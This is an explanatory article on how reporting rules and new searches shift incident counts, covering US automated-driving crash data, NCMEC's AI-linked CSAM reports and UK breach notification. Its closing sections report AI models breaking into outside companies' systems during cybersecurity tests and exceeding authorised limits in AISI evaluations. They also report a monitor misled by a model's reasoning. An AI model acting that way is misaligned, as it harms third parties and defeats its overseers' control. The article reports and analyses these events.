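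Even if the patient dies, people could disagree about whether the incident is reportable. The AI Act covers harm that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to, and a death from delayed treatment is a natural example of indirect harm. SB 53 requires a loss of control "causing" death and does not mention indirect causes. The developer could argue that the patient died of an illness, that the hospital should have had a paper backup, and that its model caused only an outage. If the developer believed this, it might decide in good faith that it had nothing to report in California.

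## How a 2025 rule change altered US automated-driving crash counts

Laws on frontier models are too new to have produced a long series of counts, but American road safety regulation already has. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes of cars that drive themselves or share the driving with a human. On June 16, 2025, the agency changed which crashes companies must report, and how. The cars drove the same way just before and after that date, so a sudden rise or fall in the count then would reflect the rule change.

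The rule is an order that NHTSA serves on named companies, 106 of them in May 2026. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) applied from May 2023 until NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) replaced it. Both versions define a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company must report once it has "notice" of a qualifying crash from any source, including a newspaper or a customer complaint, whether or not it has checked the facts. Companies that fail to report risk civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

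NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects that might justify an investigation or a recall. One informative crash report is more useful for that purpose than a complete count, which explains many of the choices that make the data hard to use as statistics.

### Automated driving and driver assistance

The order covers two technologies, automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance systems. An automated driving system performs the entire task of driving, at least on certain roads or in certain conditions. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has such a system, and a prototype with a safety driver also counts as having one if its developer means it to drive itself eventually. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time while a human watches the road and stays ready to act. Carmakers have installed Level 2 systems in millions of cars, most of them privately owned.

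Companies must report less serious crashes for automated driving than for driver assistance. An operator has to file a report if its robotaxi scratches a parked car, but no report is required if a private car does the same with driver assistance on. Driver-assistance crashes are reportable only when something more serious happens, such as a death or an air bag going off. In both cases, the system must have been on at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, though a failed attempt to switch it on also counts.

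### What changed on June 16, 2025

The new order made fewer crashes reportable and reduced the number of reports per crash. An analyst can often allow for this by discarding old records that would no longer qualify, but only if companies had to record the details needed to identify them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), the data dictionary for the older records, lists 137 fields but omits one important figure.

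| Change | Effect on the count | Can old records match the new rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Less serious automated-driving crashes must involve property damage. If it is $1,000 or less, the automated vehicle must also have struck something or been the only vehicle in the crash | Fewer crashes | Only roughly, because the old records contain no dollar amounts |
| A tow-away alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable | Fewer crashes | Mostly, using the fields for towing, air bags and injuries |
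| A vehicle must strike a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, whose mere involvement used to be enough | Fewer crashes | Partly, using the "Crash With" field and the written narrative |
| One company usually reports a crash, where several once had to | Fewer reports, same crashes | Yes, where the "Same Incident ID" is reliable |
| Companies file fewer updates | Fewer reports, same crashes | Yes, by keeping only the latest version |
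| Companies with nothing to report no longer file a monthly report | Fewer reports, same crashes | Yes, by report type |
| The one-day deadline for the worst crashes becomes five days | Same total, but some reports arrive a month later | Yes, by using the month of the crash |
| NHTSA's charts sort crashes by the system that was "engaged" instead of the system with which the car was "equipped" | Crashes move between charts, and unknown cases disappear | Yes, because the old records have both fields |

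The changes to reports cause few problems for anyone who counts each crash only once, but the changes to the definition are harder to correct for.

### Minor crashes and the $1,000 test

Under the old rule, companies had to report every automated-driving crash, however minor. The new rule exempts only some crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two orders, gives an example of a crash that no longer has to be reported. Another vehicle hits the automated one and causes less than $1,000 of damage, and nobody needs a hospital or a tow truck. If the automated vehicle had hit the other one, its operator would still have to report the crash.

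NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice about extending the program, that it wanted to filter out many crashes in which someone ran into a stationary automated vehicle. It acknowledges that automation can contribute to such crashes. For example, a robotaxi could stop in a busy lane for no good reason. But the agency says that the more severe cases remain reportable and that, in its experience, "fender bender" reports are less likely to lead to further action.

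The reporting threshold is a sensible way to choose which crashes to investigate, but it changes the mix of crashes in the data. Suppose automated vehicles have 100 minor crashes, striking something in 40 and getting hit in 60. If 30 of those 60 now fall below the threshold, the reported total drops to 70, and the share in which the automated vehicle struck something rises from 40% to 57%. Someone looking only at that share would think the cars were driving worse than before.

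Apart from the $1,000 threshold, the new wording also excludes some crashes with minor injuries. The old order covered crashes that caused any injury, but the new one requires property damage unless the crash meets one of the more serious criteria. If a bump damages neither car but gives a passenger a sore neck, and the passenger doesn't go to a hospital, the company no longer has to report it. Such crashes are probably uncommon, but they are a reason to be careful with any count of "all injuries" that spans the change.

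The $1,000 threshold may also exclude fewer crashes over time. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, told NHTSA that a fender bender could easily cost more than $1,000 on a modern vehicle, especially one with automated-driving sensors. If so, the threshold excludes few crashes today. It will exclude even fewer as repairs get more expensive, and the crash count will gradually rise even if the rule stays the same.

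The new rule is hard to apply to old records because their property-damage field records only "yes", "no" or "unknown", with no estimate of the cost. Other fields, including the vehicle's movement and speed before the crash and the parts of each vehicle that made contact, usually show which vehicle hit the other. An analyst can therefore identify crashes that the new rule might have excluded, but cannot tell which ones it would have.

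An invented month shows how much this can matter. Before the change, NHTSA receives 400 automated-driving reports. After the analyst removes updates and duplicates, 300 crashes remain:

- 130 had a serious outcome, such as an air bag deployment, and would count under either rule.
- 90 were minor, but the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved, so they would also still count.
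- 80 were minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one. They would count only if the damage exceeded $1,000, which nobody recorded.

Under the new rule, the count would therefore have been between 220 and 300. If companies report 250 crashes in a comparable month after the change, the number of crashes counted on the same basis could have changed by anything from a 17% fall to a 14% rise. Comparing the raw figures, 400 reports and then 250 crashes, would give an apparent fall of 38%.

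The analyst can get a firmer answer by excluding the doubtful category, minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one, from both periods. If 45 of the 250 later crashes were of this kind, the count falls 7%, from 220 to 205. This comparison covers fewer crashes than either official count, but it includes the same kinds of crashes in both periods.

Crashes in which an air bag deployed are even simpler to compare. Both orders required a report within five days if an air bag deployed in any vehicle in the crash, and the old records have separate fields for the air bags of the automated vehicle and of the other vehicle. According to the Alliance, air bag deployment is also the most common reason for reports under the new order. A count of only these crashes should have the same definition before and after June 2025, although it would still depend on how many crashes companies hear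 about.

### Tow-aways and vulnerable road users

The biggest change for driver assistance is that a company no longer has to report a crash solely because a vehicle needed towing. The new order keeps that criterion only for automated driving. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency's formal justification for collecting the reports, confirms in a footnote that the old order applied this criterion to both technologies. Sidley's comparison says that the duty to report tow-aways within five days has not changed, which is true only of automated driving.

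Consumer Reports singled out this change when it criticized the new order, arguing that the Transportation Department should strengthen the program instead of scaling it back. The objection has some force, because the data now omit some crashes that could be good evidence of a defect. For example, a car on driver assistance may drift into a barrier, break its suspension and need a tow truck, even though its air bags don't deploy and its driver is unhurt. NHTSA's general defence is that it kept the types of report that had most informed its past investigations, and that automated driving deserves closer oversight because no human is driving.

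Anyone comparing driver-assistance crashes before and after the change can remove most of the old crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. The records show whether each vehicle was towed, whether its air bags deployed, and how severe the worst alleged injury was. This filter is imperfect because companies could answer "unknown" to any of these questions, and the injury field records severity, which only approximates whether someone went to a hospital.

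The new order also narrowed the reporting rule for crashes involving "vulnerable road users", mainly pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The old order covered any crash in which such a person was injured, was riding a vehicle that got damaged, or allegedly contributed by influencing how someone drove. Under the new order, their involvement triggers a report only if a vehicle strikes them. If a cyclist swerved, a car on driver assistance braked hard, and the car behind ran into it, the old order required a report within a day. The new order requires none unless somebody goes to a hospital or an air bag deploys.

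The "Crash With" field shows what the reporting company's own vehicle hit, so it misses a pedestrian whom another vehicle struck. The written narrative may mention the pedestrian, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential, and the agency withholds those parts while it considers the request.

### Duplicates and empty reports

A single robotaxi crash can involve a company that built the car, another that wrote the driving software and a third that operates the service. The old order required each of them to report the crash. Now only one needs to, unless another has materially different information. NHTSA found that duplicate reports added little to its investigations and sometimes confused staff, who could not always tell that two reports described the same crash.

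Counting rows in the old files overstates the number of crashes and shows a fall in 2025, when the duplicates stopped. NHTSA assigns a Same Incident ID so that users can group reports of one crash, but it warns that the ID can be wrong or absent when details such as the vehicle identification number are missing. Some duplicates will therefore remain in the old data. The new rule should produce fewer of them, so even a count that groups reports by ID may still show a small, artificial decline.

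The order also used to require a company with no new crashes or updates to confirm this every month in a "No New or Updated Incident Report". The new order ended both this requirement and the compulsory ten-day update on the most serious crashes. The monthly confirmations never represented crashes, so they are easy to remove from old data.

The rule change made a missing report harder to interpret. When every company had to file every month, NHTSA could compare the reports with its list of companies, and a missing one was a sign of a violation. A company that falsely denied having anything to report would have been making an untruthful statement to a federal agency. Now a company may file nothing because it had no crashes, failed to report them or has stopped operating, and an analyst can't tell which. A zero under California's SB 53 is just as ambiguous.

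The old reports were not strong evidence of safety either, because they confirmed only that a company had received no notice of a crash. A company that knew little about its cars could truthfully file one every month. NHTSA says it checks police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints to make sure companies report what they should. Those checks are likely to work better for serious crashes than for minor ones, which attract less attention.

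### From "equipped" to "engaged"

In addition to changing the rule, NHTSA changed how it sorts crashes in the charts on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. It used to sort them by whether the vehicle was equipped with an automated driving system, and now sorts them by which type of system was engaged before the crash. If a car with both an automated mode and a driver-assistance mode crashes while the human is using driver assistance, the crash now appears among the driver-assistance crashes instead of the automated-driving ones.

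This is a better way to classify crashes because it describes what the car was doing rather than what it could have done. But it can lower the automated-driving total and raise the driver-assistance total even if companies submit the same reports. The charts also leave out reports that list the engaged system as unknown, which lowers both totals. Companies have also mistaken each technology for the other on their forms, and NHTSA is still working with them on corrections.

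The old records contain both fields, so an analyst can apply the newer method throughout. But a chart saved in early 2025 and one from 2026 cover different sets of crashes.

### The join in the data

Even with matching definitions, crashes just before June 16 are hard to separate from those just after. NHTSA keeps reports from before that date in an archive and later ones in new files, and it publishes the month of each crash but not the day. Nobody outside the agency can use the published dates to tell a crash on June 10 from one on June 20.

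The deadlines also complicate the comparison, because companies have until the 15th of the following month to report minor automated-driving crashes. June 15, 2025, was a Sunday, so reports on crashes they had learned of in May were due on Monday, June 16, the day the new order took effect. Some May crashes may therefore be in the new files. Reports on minor crashes from early June were not due until July 15, a month after the new order had replaced the old one, so some companies may have applied the new criteria to them. The safest course is to leave May and June out of the comparison.

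Counts for the most recent months are also unreliable because companies often learn about crashes late. A chart by month of crash will usually appear to fall at the end, but the last few points will rise as more reports arrive.

### How many reports NHTSA expects

In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA projected that companies would report 5,425 automated-driving crashes and 3,704 driver-assistance crashes a year, or about 452 and 309 a month. Federal agencies must make such projections to show how much paperwork they are imposing. NHTSA initially considered the driver-assistance figure a high-end estimate, but now says it is consistent with the reports received since the change. That suggests companies are reporting roughly 300 driver-assistance crashes a month under the new rule.

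The notice also gives a total of 9,574 "responses" a year, but this is not a count of crashes because it includes 445 updates to earlier reports. The estimated time that companies spend on reporting fell 39%, from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Much of the drop comes from companies no longer filing duplicate and empty reports.

NHTSA expects 5,425 reportable automated-driving crashes a year and 3,704 driver-assistance crashes, even though driver assistance is far more common. The Alliance says that Level 2 systems with hands-on steering were available in roughly half of new vehicles in model year 2025. Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the reporting definitions, so the estimates alone don't show that automated driving is more dangerous. NHTSA expects 2,615 of the automated-driving crashes to be minor ones that would not be reportable for driver assistance. The remaining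 2,810 are fewer than the driver-assistance crashes, and they include tow-aways, which no longer count for driver assistance.

Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from differences in detection. Robotaxis carry many cameras and sensors, and their operators monitor them closely. When a private car crashes while using driver assistance, its manufacturer may not find out unless the car sends data automatically or the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry (data that cars transmit remotely) may report more crashes than one without it simply because it knows about more of them.

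Suppose two carmakers' vehicles each have 100 reportable crashes a year. One carmaker receives data from every car and learns of 95. The other relies on its customers and learns of 30. Judged by reported crashes, the first looks three times as dangerous. If the second installs telemetry, its reported crashes will triple within a year or two, even if its cars become somewhat safer.

Companies must state how they first learned of each crash, and the options in the data dictionary include telematics, complaints, the police and the media. If a company's total jumps and it learned of nearly all the additional crashes through telematics, better detection is a likely explanation. These entries can't show how many crashes a company still misses, because crashes that nobody notices aren't recorded.

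Wallace, McCarty and Lohr (2026), writing for Consumer Reports, urged NHTSA to ensure that no safety-critical incident goes unreported because of how a manufacturer chooses to access its vehicle data. NHTSA replied that its definition of "notice" already includes information from any source and in any form, not only telemetry. That is correct, but the definition covers only information that a company has received, so a company that collects less will have less to report.

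### Mileage, the 30-second window and other objections

NHTSA does not collect the mileage of each company's fleet, and in May 2026 it declined commenters' requests to start. It said that the order is an early-warning mechanism, not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that adding fleet mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies. The agency can still request mileage when it investigates a particular company. The "Mileage" field in the older records contains the odometer reading of the vehicle that crashed, so adding up the entries would not give a fleet's total mileage.

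The argument that reporting mileage is a burden is not very convincing for robotaxi operators, which know how far their vehicles travel and already report it to California. The argument is stronger for driver assistance, because a carmaker without telemetry may not know how many miles its customers drive with the system on. Estimates of uneven quality could also make the resulting crash rates look more reliable than they are.

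The Alliance also said the data is of limited use for meaningful analysis because it isn't adjusted for miles driven or number of vehicles. But it mainly proposed ending driver-assistance reporting, arguing that the driver remains in control of these cars and that NHTSA can learn of defects from other reports and consumer complaints. NHTSA refused because driver-assistance reports have informed numerous investigations. If it had agreed, the official count of driver-assistance crashes would have fallen to zero while the number of cars with the technology continued to grow.

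That growth also matters for the existing count. According to the Alliance, more than a quarter of model year 2021 vehicles and about a third of model year 2023 vehicles have Level 2 features. Because cars stay on the road for many years, the share of all cars with driver assistance will keep rising long after the share of new cars with it levels off, and the number of crash reports will probably rise too.

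The Alliance also thought the estimate of 3,704 was too low and missed most of the work, because a carmaker has to review every crash it hears about to find out whether it must be reported. Carmakers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022 under a separate reporting rule, although many did not involve driver assistance. NHTSA stood by its estimate.

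The Alliance wanted to reduce the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with European practice. NHTSA kept it at 30 seconds to allow for the time it takes to transfer control between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about which is in control. It added that a significant change "may also make it difficult to compare reporting trends with prior versions".

The data dictionary supports this concern. It has a field for the most advanced system engaged at any time in the last 30 seconds, but none for how long before impact the driver took over. If NHTSA had adopted a five-second window, nobody could have used the standard fields to remove the crashes in which a driver took over 12 seconds before impact. NHTSA introduced the $1,000 test even though it has the same problem. Adding a field for estimated damage a year before the threshold took effect would have made the two periods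 much easier to compare.

NHTSA rejected other commenters' requests to include near misses and cases in which automation avoided a collision, because reporting these would increase the burden on companies. It also declined to require independent verification, because that would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. In draft comments, the AAMVA, an association of motor vehicle administrators, supported a three-year extension and called the order the only mechanism of its kind now operating.

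The series may soon have another break. The current order lasts three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. The agency has said it will reconsider the 30-second window when it does so.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

NHTSA doesn't collect mileage, so anyone calculating a crash rate has to get it elsewhere. Waymo, which runs a large American robotaxi service, publishes how far its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used those miles and the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers.

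Waymo has had to report even the slightest scrape, while statistics on human drivers come mainly from police records, and people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. Comparing total crashes per mile would therefore make Waymo look much worse than it is. Instead, the researchers compared only crashes with similar outcomes: those with any reported injury, those in which an air bag deployed, and those with a suspected serious injury or death. They also matched the human data to the places and types of road where Waymo operates.

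In another adjustment, the researchers count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but two vehicles have crashed, and the denominator of the crash rate includes the miles driven by both. Waymo's figures usually include only one of the vehicles in each crash. If humans drive 100 million miles and have 100 two-car crashes, the rate is one crash per million miles but two crashed vehicles per million miles. The second figure is the fair comparison with a robotaxi fleet.

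NHTSA researchers estimated in 2023 that police never learn of about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property. To correct for this, analysts divide the human injury crash rate by 0.68, the share of injury crashes that police record, which raises the rate by 47%. The correction makes Waymo look better, and critics can reasonably ask whether a national estimate is right for Phoenix or San Francisco. But if Waymo's injury crash rate were 80% below the adjusted human rate, it would still be 71% below the unadjusted one.

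In 56.7 million miles of driving through January 2025, Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates than the human benchmarks for all three outcomes. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval, 87% to 99%). Waymo's rate was not significantly higher in any of the study's 11 crash types.

The researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage used as the denominator and has a strong interest in the result. Outsiders can check part of the work because the crash reports are public, and a false report to NHTSA could bring penalties. Choosing which human drivers to compare the cars with is a more basic difficulty. The benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, as well as old cars without modern safety features. That is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis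 replace average traffic, but a sober, careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

The study also can't establish much about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average less than one over the 56.7 million miles the study covers. That is too little driving to tell whether Waymo is several times safer than human drivers in this respect or somewhat more dangerous.

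The study's data end before the 2025 rule change, but later updates will cover periods before and after it. Air bag deployments should remain comparable, because they were reportable under both orders. Injury crashes will be harder to compare, because Waymo no longer has to report a minor injury that involves no property damage and no trip to a hospital. A later study that found a small drop in Waymo's injury rate after June 2025 would have to rule out the change in reporting as the cause.

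## How reporting duties and new searches raise counts

In the counting identity, a search for unnoticed cases raises the detection rate, while a duty to report known ones raises the reporting rate. Searches tend to find old cases in large batches, often from a single organisation. Reporting duties mostly add new cases as they happen, from many organisations at once, and many of these cases are minor.

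### AI-related reports of child sexual abuse material

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US clearinghouse for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Federal law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the CyberTipline once they become aware of it, but does not require them to look for it. A company that scans its files may therefore make a million reports while one that doesn't scan may make none.

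NCMEC counted 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon AI Services accounted for most of the 22-fold increase from 2024 to 2025. It submitted more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after detecting suspected CSAM in datasets for training AI models, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

Amazon filed 380,000 of the roughly 485,000 "generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025. It had compared its training data with a database of digital fingerprints of known CSAM, which shows real victims. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society cites Amazon's statement that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. *The New York Times* corrected its story to say that the total covered both AI-generated material and attempts to create it. Techdirt points out that the correction was still wrong about nearly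 80% of the reports, which involved no AI-generated CSAM.

The reporting form made this mistake easy. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which a company might tick if a user had made an abusive image with AI, a user had typed a prompt asking for one, or an old photograph had turned up in a dataset. NCMEC could not tell these cases apart without further details, and Amazon supplied few. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that Amazon said it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024.

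NCMEC has since published a breakdown that separates the two problems:

| AI-linked reports in 2025 | Number | Subject of the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | Over 1.1 million | Suspected CSAM already in the datasets |
| Other training data | Over 12,000 | CSAM already in the datasets |
| Offenders' use of AI | Over 182,000 | People possessing AI-generated CSAM, generating it or trying to |
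| Remainder | Roughly 200,000 | Other links between AI and exploitation |

The remainder is 1.5 million minus the other rows, so it could be off by tens of thousands. NCMEC applies the AI label broadly, to files, chats and activity in which AI had some connection to the exploitation.

Reports about training data matter because the images show real children and nobody should train a model on them. But the number of these reports depends on how much data a company scans, so it is a poor measure of how often offenders use AI. The 182,000 reports in the third row are a better measure. NCMEC received only 67,000 AI-linked reports of every kind in 2024. Assuming companies labelled reports consistently, those about offenders' use of AI must have risen at least 2.7-fold, an increase that Amazon's scans do not explain.

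Even this is an increase in reports. NCMEC lists just over 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM, so attempts probably make up most of the 182,000. A company that improves its filter for such attempts will report more of them, and fewer will succeed.

The total, which many people read as a measure of AI-generated abuse, could also fall sharply for reasons unrelated to abuse. It could drop by a million reports if Amazon has less new training data to scan in 2026 or groups its findings into fewer reports.

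### The REPORT Act and bundling

The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, also affected the CyberTipline's figures by extending companies' reporting duty beyond CSAM to online enticement and child sex trafficking. In 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158%, to 1.4 million, and reports of trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes much of the increase to the act, and describes the trafficking figures as a "more realistic reflection" of how many children are being sold for sex online.

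A small part of the rise occurred because the duty was in force for all of 2025 but for just under eight months of 2024. If companies had filed nothing before the act and then reported at a constant monthly rate, the yearly total would have risen by about 54%. The actual increases were much larger, so companies must also have been reporting more each month or encountering more cases.

Financial sextortion offers a rough way to separate those explanations. In these cases, which NCMEC counts as online enticement, an offender persuades a victim, often a teenage boy, to send a sexual image and then demands money. Reports of financial sextortion rose by 37% in 2025, to 137 a day, while reports of all online enticement rose by 158%. Financial sextortion was notorious before the act, so companies had more reason to report it voluntarily than they had to report vaguer kinds of enticement. The difference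 suggests that the duty accounts for much of the wider category's rise, though the other crimes in that category may have increased faster than financial sextortion did.

"Bundling" lowered the number of reports instead. When an abusive video goes viral, thousands of people may share it, and each share could once produce its own report. In 2024 NCMEC began letting companies combine these duplicates. Its total fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but those 20.5 million covered 29.2 million separate incidents. Bundling explains 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop, or 55%. The rest of the drop doesn't necessarily mean there was less abuse, because Meta was extending end-to-end encryption on Messenger, which prevents it from scanning messages it could once read.

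The total for 2025 was 21.3 million reports, only 4% higher than in 2024. Amazon's scans contributed over 1.1 million reports, nearly all of them new, and enticement reports rose by about 860,000. Reports of everything else must therefore have fallen by roughly a million, so the small rise in the total conceals large changes in both directions.

### Compulsory breach notification in the UK

Until May 25, 2018, most British organisations could choose whether to tell the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, that they had lost or exposed personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then made notification compulsory within 72 hours of discovery, unless the breach was unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The ICO received around 3,300 reports in the year from April 2017. Between May 25, 2018, and May 1, 2019, it received around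 14,000, more than four times as many.

If the number of qualifying breaches stayed the same, organisations were less than a quarter as likely to report one before the GDPR as they were afterwards. This is plausible because reporting a mistake to a regulator invites an investigation, which organisations could usually avoid before the GDPR by keeping quiet. Under the GDPR, regulators could fine them for not reporting.

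Some of the new reports were unnecessary. In September 2018, James Dipple-Johnstone, the ICO's deputy commissioner for operations, said that its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week, and that about a third of the callers decided after talking to staff that their breach didn't need reporting. Organisations that didn't call first may have reported similar cases to be safe. The ICO closed more than 12,000 cases in the GDPR's first year. It required the organisation to act in around 17.5% of them, and fewer than 0.5% ended in an improvement plan or a fine.

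The British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey provides some independent evidence on whether breaches themselves became more common, because it asks a sample of businesses about breaches and attacks whether or not they told a regulator. The share that had identified at least one in the previous year fell from 43% in the 2018 survey to 32% in 2019, while the median number among affected businesses rose from four to six. Neither figure shows anything close to a fourfold increase.

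The survey is an imperfect check because it covers cyberattacks, including failed ones, while many breaches reported to the ICO are simple mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person. The GDPR may also have affected the answers, and the 2019 survey report suggested that some businesses had become less willing to admit to breaches. The survey makes a fourfold rise in breaches very unlikely, but can't rule out a rise of, say, 20%.

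### The break-ins during AI tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Many of the events were months old, but because the disclosures came within eight weeks, they made it look as though AI models had suddenly become much harder to contain.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking records of its own tests for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by the end of the next day. All three involved tests built by Irregular, an outside security company, in which a misconfiguration had given the models internet access they were not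 supposed to have. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27.

Irregular also ran tests for other developers. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on July 29 of a similar incident involving OpenAI's models. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that an Irregular spokesperson said the company had notified all the relevant labs in late July, and that Google's incidents and the others stemmed from the same security issues. The dates suggest that OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's review, which led to the discoveries at the other companies, though Irregular may have had other reasons to check its work.

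| Incidents in Irregular's tests | Happened | Developer learned | Became public | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | April to July | July 24 | July 30 | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI, one incident | By late July | July 29 | August 4 | Notice from Irregular |
| Meta, one incident | By late July | Late July | August 5 | Notice from Irregular |
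| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | August | September 9 | Gathering records for an outside review |
| Google, three incidents | May | Late July | September 18 | Notice from Irregular |

A count by publication date would show no incidents before July 30 and nine in the following seven weeks. A count by event date would show one in January, three in May and the rest between April and July. The incidents went undetected until someone searched for them. None of the developers had noticed theirs at the time, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30.

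No law prompted the disclosure of the Anthropic and Meta incidents. Mission Local reports that California's SB 53 did not cover them, and in August 2026 a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) urged the federal government to require disclosure of such tests. Anthropic published its findings voluntarily. Shepparton News recounts that Meta confirmed its incident only after Mann reported it from unnamed sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates the confirmation to August 5.

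Google waited longest to confirm its incidents. It had known about them since late July but confirmed them on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* had found out. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure. Without the Journal's report, a count based on public sources might still be missing three of the nine incidents. A retrospective review can find old incidents, but the number that other people hear about often depends on publicity.

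The nine incidents also share a contractor and a type of misconfiguration, like a single faulty part in several makes of car. The fault was real, and it was a further problem that the models would attack real companies. But the incidents, which four developers disclosed, are not independent evidence of a trend towards AI models getting out of control.

The OECD's automated monitor recorded the cluster of incidents inconsistently. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1 but places the break-ins between April and July. Meta's single incident appears to have produced two entries, both dated August 6. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) treats changes to the other company's systems as harm to property, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During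 Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred.

### How much more there was to find

The first results of a search are rarely complete. CTech, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had found further instances of agents breaching containment while reviewing the Hugging Face case, although apparently none of those agents had left OpenAI's network. In its first review, Anthropic missed a batch of records that included the January incident. It found them in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR.

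Anthropic says it then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity testing. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. It covered more than 3,000 times as many records as the earlier search, so further searches of the same material probably won't raise Anthropic's count much.

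That conclusion depends on what share of cases the scan catches. It found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but a scan that caught only half of all cases would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor it was testing would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated.

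Another case from the same summer came to light through security monitoring, not a search of old records. On July 25 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began an evaluation in which it deliberately gave models internet access. On July 28 its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond what it had authorised. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved a model from another lab. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's tests.

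AISI's 19 events were new when it found them, so they are good evidence that the latest models sometimes ignored limits in July 2026. They don't show whether models did so more often than in 2025. AISI would have to run the same test, with the same monitoring, on older models to find that out.

### Signs that a rise comes from searching

Old event dates are the clearest sign of a search effect. If a count jumps in July but most of the new cases happened before July, a sudden change in behaviour that month cannot explain the jump. At least seven of the nine incidents in Irregular's tests predate the start of Anthropic's review. Amazon's matches also involve older material, because a fingerprint database can contain only material that is already known.

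But the incidents' old dates explain only why the count jumped when it did, and the underlying events may still have been increasing. Anthropic has run cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025, yet the earliest break-in it has found is from January 2026. If its wider search went back to February 2025, about eleven months of testing produced no serious incident and the next seven produced four. That would suggest a real increase, perhaps because the models had become more capable or because Anthropic was running more tests. To tell which, an analyst would need the number of runs in each month. The first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but an average over the whole period can't show a trend.

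A new reporting duty can quadruple a count without adding any old cases, so their absence doesn't rule out a change in reporting. British organisations, for example, had to report breaches within 72 hours of discovering them, so most of the ICO's additional cases were recent.

Another sign is that one reporter, or one source of cases, accounts for most of the rise. An analyst can remove that source and see how much of the rise remains. Without Amazon, AI-linked reports to NCMEC still rose from at most 67,000 to around 400,000, so Amazon's scans account for most of the added reports but not for this sixfold rise. An analyst should also check whether concentration is normal for the series. Five companies submitted more than 75% of company reports to the CyberTipline in 2025, so an analyst should expect one company to dominate some category.

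A company that files most of the reports may also have a real problem. If a company released an image generator with weak safeguards, it might suddenly account for most reports of AI-generated CSAM because many offenders had started using it. Checking whether the company changed its product or its scanning would distinguish this from Amazon's case. The common source of the 2026 break-ins was a contractor with a real fault. Removing its tests from the count would correctly show that the cluster was less widespread than it looked, but would also discard nine real break-ins.

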